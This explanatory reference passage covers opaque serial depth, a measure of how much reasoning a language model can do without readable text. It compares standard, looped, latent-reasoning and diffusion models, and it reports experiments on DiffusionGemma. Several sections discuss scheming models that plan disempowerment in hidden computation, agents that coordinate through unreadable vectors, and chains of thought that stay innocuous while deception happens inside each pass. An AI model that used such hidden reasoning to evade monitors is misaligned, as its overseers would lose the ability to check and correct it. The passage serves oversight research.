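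A bias toward shallow circuits would also restrict only what a model does between one written token and the next. A model that writes out its reasoning can plan over thousands of steps, even if each forward pass is shallow. Hubinger suggests that chain of thought may bring a mild speed prior if training rewards short reasoning. Deception would then be wasteful on easy questions, but on hard ones the model would need long reasoning anyway. Carlsmith lists forcing models to plan in readable text among the ways to put scheming at a greater disadvantage. If models have to write out long plans, people also get a chance to read them.

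### How written steps add depth

Squaring 3 repeatedly, and keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. Each result depends on the one before. Complexity theorists conjecture that working in parallel can't speed up this kind of task much when the numbers are large. A transformer that must answer immediately has to fit all the squarings into its layers. If it writes down each result, it can read the result back as input and needs only enough layers for one squaring.

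*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* uses the same idea to prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T gates. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token and uses attention to find the inputs of the next gate among the tokens it has already written.

Written steps expand the class of problems a transformer can solve only if their number grows fast enough with the length of the input. The same work proves that if the number grows only as the logarithm of that length, transformers with fixed depth and precision gain essentially nothing. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps. If each step is a 0 or a 1, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains, so a shallow circuit could check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with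 Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly finds that a logarithmic number of steps adds little, while a number proportional to the input's length adds real power on sequential problems. These results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. In practice, ten written tokens still let a 96-layer model run up to 960 further layers in sequence.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with and without written reasoning. Writing out the steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two tests that mostly require recalling facts. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell as problems required more steps in sequence, but it stayed roughly level when the models wrote out the steps.

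Serial depth may not explain the whole gain, because written tokens also add parallel computation. That is probably why filler numbers helped Gemini 3 Pro in Greenblatt's tests. Some models may also have seen the factual tests in training. The theorem that inspired Kurtulush's study guarantees failure only for prompts longer than about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, so it can't explain failures on problems a paragraph long.

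### Counting the steps between readable points

A model that passed internal vectors instead of words from one pass to the next could run just as long a chain of reasoning, but nobody could read the steps. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a measure of this unreadable serial computation, called *opaque serial depth*. They treat everything a model does between receiving a prompt and finishing its answer as one graph of elementary operations, or circuit, and mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. Since many circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size.

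The toy network from the start of this reference needs 9 steps from input to output. If it runs three times, using each output as the next input, the longest path through the whole calculation has 27 steps. The network does the same work whether or not people can read the intermediate outputs, but the opaque serial depth is 9 if they can read both, 18 if they can read only the first, and 27 if they can read neither.

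Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on its depth from the circuit given by a model's design. They did this by hand for Gemma 3 and wrote a program that works for other networks. The program misses some simplifications, so its figures are 27% to 29% higher than those calculated by hand.

| Gemma 3 model | Layers | Bound found by hand | Bound found by the program |
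|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the parameter count grows about 27-fold but the bound grows only 2.6-fold, because much of the added size is width.

They also ran the program on a mixture-of-experts model that has 91 billion parameters and uses about 11 billion for each token. Its bound was 4,096, far below the 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they suggest that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower than ordinary ones. One model is weak evidence for this, especially since it had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48. They also evaluated it at 512 tokens instead of at a full-length input, though their formula implies that input length makes little difference. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*,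 later used the same program on Gemma 4 and found the opposite: the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version had a bound of 21,235, and the ordinary 31-billion-parameter version had 13,750. The number and design of the layers evidently matter more than whether a model uses experts.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

The measure depends on someone deciding which points are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or looking at what training optimized it for. In September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a rule that developers can apply before they train a model. A point counts only if it is *natural-language-rooted*:

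- the model first learned to produce ordinary human-readable material there, such as text, code or images
- nobody has since added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw vectors
- nobody has changed the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data.

They add that gradients must not flow backward through the point, because training could then adjust it to suit the next layer regardless of what the words mean. A model that averages the vectors for several candidate words and feeds the average back fails this standard, since none of its training text contained a blend of words.

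By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure for the same model. They allow each elementary step to be any operation on two 32-bit values, so a single step can do more. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 26 layers, 1,152 numbers and 32,768 tokens, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Because the totals depend so much on the method, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated in the same way.

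### Standard, looped and latent-reasoning models

On this measure, ordinary scaling adds hidden depth slowly. In open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Sheffield and colleagues combine this with the usual relation between model size and training compute, and with fivefold yearly growth in compute. They estimate that depth grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that writes out its reasoning has a hidden depth above 17,000.

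Design changes can add far more. In a *latent-reasoning* model, such as Meta's experimental COCONUT, the last layer's vector goes directly back into the first layer, and the model may repeat this many times before it writes a word. The table compares designs with a depth of 2,000 per pass, about the same as Gemma 3 1B.

| Design | What passes on without becoming text | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
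| Standard, with 1,000 written tokens of reasoning | Nothing that the next pass can build on from its first layer | 2,000 |
| Looped, running all its layers four times per token | The state after each loop | 8,000 |
| Latent reasoning, with 1,000 unwritten steps | The final vector of each step | 2,000,000 |
| Unreadable memory that the model keeps rewriting | Stored vectors | No fixed limit |

How much depth looping adds depends on the design. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model, but even this doubling adds as much depth as several years of ordinary scaling. In one proposed variant, loops at different depths share the states that attention looks up, so depth grows with every token.

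Developers have a reason to want models to reason in internal vectors instead of written tokens, which can carry much less information. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, so a token carries at most 18 bits. Its internal vector has 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits, which is 1,024 times as many. Reasoning in words discards nearly all of that at every step, though attention can still retrieve some of it from stored states. But Engels and colleagues point out that models learn to reason in language from the start, and that getting them to reason in another form would probably take a lot of training.

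Latent reasoning makes models harder to oversee. Sheffield and colleagues argue that many of the most worrying tasks, such as planning to disempower people, need long serial thinking in which a model develops a plan and revises it. A model with little hidden depth has to do that thinking in text. A latent-reasoning model could do it without writing anything, and interpretability tools can't yet replace reading the text. Sheffield and colleagues also expect latent-reasoning models to be harder to interpret from the inside, since they would be under less pressure to use human concepts or follow one line of thought at a time. If many agents exchanged vectors instead of messages, they could work together without leaving readable records. Serial depth doesn't fully capture that danger, so the researchers suggest also tracking how much computation happens between readable points.

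### A diffusion model whose hidden states turned out to be mostly readable

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, is a test case. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a vector for each position that blends the candidate words.

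Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016 if people can't read these intermediate states, 28.6 times the bound for the Gemma 4 model it is based on. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the figure is often about a third of that bound. If people can read the states, the bound falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

To find out which figure is more appropriate, they replaced each blend with one that kept only words with a probability above 3%. Scores on mathematics, science and programming tests didn't fall. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these words matched, or resembled, words that ended up at that position or nearby. Monitors also inferred facts about DiffusionGemma's reasoning from its text about as well as they did for Gemma 4. But DiffusionGemma's long answers span many blocks, which it writes in order like any other model,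 so this last result may be weak evidence about reasoning within a block.

Engels and colleagues distinguish *variable transparency*, being able to read each state, from *algorithmic transparency*, understanding how one state leads to the next. They asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. The model first produced 9, then filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone who read only the finished text would wrongly think that the model produced the 8 before the reasoning.

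In another case, the model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, writing "Gold" wherever the last digit was 3. It often wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The digit was necessary for the calculation but never appeared in the final answer.

Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, DiffusionGemma still counts as deep because the blended vectors aren't rooted in natural language. Developers can use the rule as a warning before training, but it can't account for a hidden state that later proves easy to read. Engels and colleagues caution that their result depends on this model's design, which pushes the vectors toward ordinary words, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make future models' hidden states much more opaque.

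### Room for hidden reasoning, and text that leaves it out

These figures are upper bounds on what an architecture allows. A low bound can rule out a long hidden calculation, but a high one doesn't show that the model has learned to do one. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a routine that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. It runs twice in each of 61 layers and adds about 100 steps each time, or about 12,200 in all. The routine has no learned parameters and can't plan, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high total as a flaw in their definition. The late layers of ordinary language models also build rather little on one another, so the chains of steps these models actually run are probably much shorter than the bounds.

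Hidden reasoning can also increase while the bound stays the same. Researchers have trained models to compress several written steps into a single pass, which leaves less of the reasoning in the text without changing the architecture or the bound. The bound also doesn't rise if training garbles a model's written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept these limitations because they want a number that developers can know in advance, and they also recommend testing directly how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning.

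Readable text need not be *faithful*, that is, describe the process that led to the answer. Under the depth argument, a model has to write down intermediate results only when a task takes more serial steps than fit into one pass. Kurtulush's models answered the factual questions almost as well without any written reasoning, so the reasoning they did write could have been a plausible account that played no part in their answers. Hubinger makes the same point about deception, which may take only a few steps. A model could carry out those steps within each pass while its text stays innocuous, so he thinks reading the chain of thought provides only slight protection.

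In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think that a deeper architecture may be a significant part of the reason, and that Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. But the cause is still unclear, and OpenAI hasn't published the architectural details needed to calculate Astra's depth.
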